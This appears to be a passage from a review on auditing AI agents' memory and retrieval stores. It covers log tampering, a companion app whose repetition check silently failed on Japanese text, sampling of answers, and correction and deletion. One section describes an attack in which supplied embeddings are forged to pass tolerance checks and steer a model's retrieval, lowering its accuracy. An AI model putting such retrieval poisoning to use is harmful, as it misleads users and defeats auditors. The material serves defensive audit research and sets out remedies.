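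*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. No benchmark in its catalogue tested the whole chain of records behind an answer, and few systems reported any protection against log tampering. An auditor investigating an operator would need that protection, because the operator usually controls the log. The review selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some that fill these gaps.

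They also separate what influenced an answer from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Even a complete log shows only that the model received the 2025 leave rule, not whether the model used it.

### Which memory claims users can check

An auditor who reads a store can also miss a fault in the program that writes to it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion that nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita kept facts about each user, observations about their habits, and notes about how it was changing itself. When an observation came up again, Lita was supposed to become more confident in it.

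This never happened for the habits or the notes. The program compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. It therefore never detected a repetition. It also discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits.

Users could list what Lita currently stored about them, but the list didn't show what Lita had discarded or failed to combine. They rated its memory of earlier conversations, which worked, above the middle of the scale. They rated its understanding of their interests at the middle, although the mechanism behind it had never run properly.

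Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check claims when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or in their own experience. A user can tell whether Lita remembered last week's conversation, but not whether repetition has strengthened an observation. Checking that requires the write log and the program's code. One of the researchers had worked from copies of Lita's notes in April 2026, but the audit revealed the fault only four months later.

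The study shows that a list of current contents is a poor substitute for a history of changes. It was small and concerned one faulty program, so it can't establish how common such failures are.

### When verified text doesn't control the search

A store with readable, verified text can still retrieve the wrong passages if it searches with embeddings that someone else supplied. Suppose a company receives a package of policy pages with their embeddings already computed. A digital signature proves who published the package, but not that each embedding was computed from its passage. A false embedding could make a passage appear for the wrong questions, and an auditor would not discover this by reading the pages.

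The same gap can occur by accident if someone corrects a page but the program doesn't compute a new embedding, because the search still uses the old one.

An auditor can check each embedding by computing it again and comparing the result with the one supplied. The two rarely match exactly, because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different processors or when it handles a different number of texts at once. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference.

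In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) found that the typical gap between the right passage and its closest competitor was only 2 to 7 degrees across five collections. If the checker allows a difference larger than this gap, a false embedding can pass the check and still change the top result.

Compressed embeddings need a larger allowance, because compression alters the honest ones too. This table gives the share of questions for which a false embedding could pass and take first place:

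| How the store keeps each number | Questions exposed |
| --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 0–5.2% |
| 8 bits | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4 bits | 55–89% |
| About 1 bit | 99.7–100% |

These figures measure exposure, and the harm may be smaller. At the smallest allowances, the competing passage is often an exact copy of the right one, so swapping them makes no difference.

Another test used a small computer running a local language model. Tampered embeddings reduced correct answers from 75% to 39% with an allowance of about 25 degrees, but the model still answered 74% correctly with an allowance of 2.6 degrees. The tampering required control over the package and a misleading note in the collection, so the embeddings alone didn't cause the drop.

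The simplest remedy is to compute every embedding from the verified text and discard the supplied ones. This took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on the small computer. For compressed stores, the checker can compute its own compressed values, compare them with the stored ones and, where the stored values pass, replace them. In tests on three types of machine, this method accepted every honestly computed embedding and gave the publisher no control over the result. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that sells software in this area, but they have released their code and data.

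For audits of past answers, the operator should also keep the embeddings the system used at the time, since embeddings recomputed later may differ slightly. A word index can fall out of date too, but a program can rebuild it from the text and check for an exact match.

### Stores too large to read

At 30 seconds each, reading the summaries of all the conversation segments in MOSS would take about 920 hours.

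People may not read much smaller stores in full either. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers whose AI agents used files of written instructions. Eleven said that as the files grew, they rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent had followed.

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to show which memories an agent uses for each response and let the developer correct them. They gave 132 people either MemoSync, an automatic memory, or Markdown files to maintain themselves. The MemoSync group did significantly better on the programming tasks and, on average, had the most accurate idea of what the agent remembered. The Markdown group also had a readable memory, so readability alone didn't produce these results. But MemoSync added several features at once, and the study concerned current work rather than past answers.

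When a store is too large to read in full, sampling logged answers is often better than sampling stored items, because many items may never have reached the model. Suppose a system gave 20,000 answers in a year, and an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. The overall error rate is then probably below 1% (3 divided by 300, at 95% confidence), but up to 200 answers could still be wrong. The auditor could also take a second sample from subjects such as pay and leave, where mistakes do more harm.

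Some faults are easier to find by counting than by reading. Lita's observations about users started with a confidence of 0.3. A search of the write log for observations that had risen above 0.3 would have found none, immediately showing that the mechanism for raising confidence was broken. A program can run this kind of search on millions of entries, including the labels and dates attached to a vector index.

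### Correcting and deleting

Correcting the leave page stops the assistant from repeating the error, but it doesn't help people who have already received the wrong answer. The auditor needs the log to identify those people and tell them. Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring a system's memory from undoing its effects elsewhere, such as a payment it has made. Restoring version 10 of the leave page likewise would not reverse a holiday booking.

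A correction also has to reach everything that depends on the old claim. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Jung and colleagues in which current memory systems scored 3% on updating dependent entries after a change. A compiled wiki is especially prone to this because both its pages and its saved answers may repeat the old claim. A vector index may also repeat it, since overlapping chunks can contain the same sentence.

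Deletion is harder because it fails if even one copy remains. In a vector index, the operator has to remove the embedding as well as the text, because researchers have recovered short texts from embeddings alone. In a wiki, the operator has to find every page that used the deleted source. In both, copies may remain in logs and backups.

Ding and colleagues describe one remedy, which withdraws everything based on a deleted item and restores only what passes a new check. It works only if the system has recorded which items came from which sources. If a model summarized ten documents and kept no record of them, nobody can tell which sentences to remove.

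The history that makes an audit possible can also prevent deletion. If an employee asks a company to erase a medical detail, removing it from the current wiki page leaves it in older versions. Springdrift's stores have the same problem because they only add records. The company can rewrite the history, but then an auditor can no longer see what information the system had at the time.

One compromise is to erase the detail but record when it was erased and which answers had used it. An auditor could then identify the affected answers but might no longer be able to tell whether they were right.
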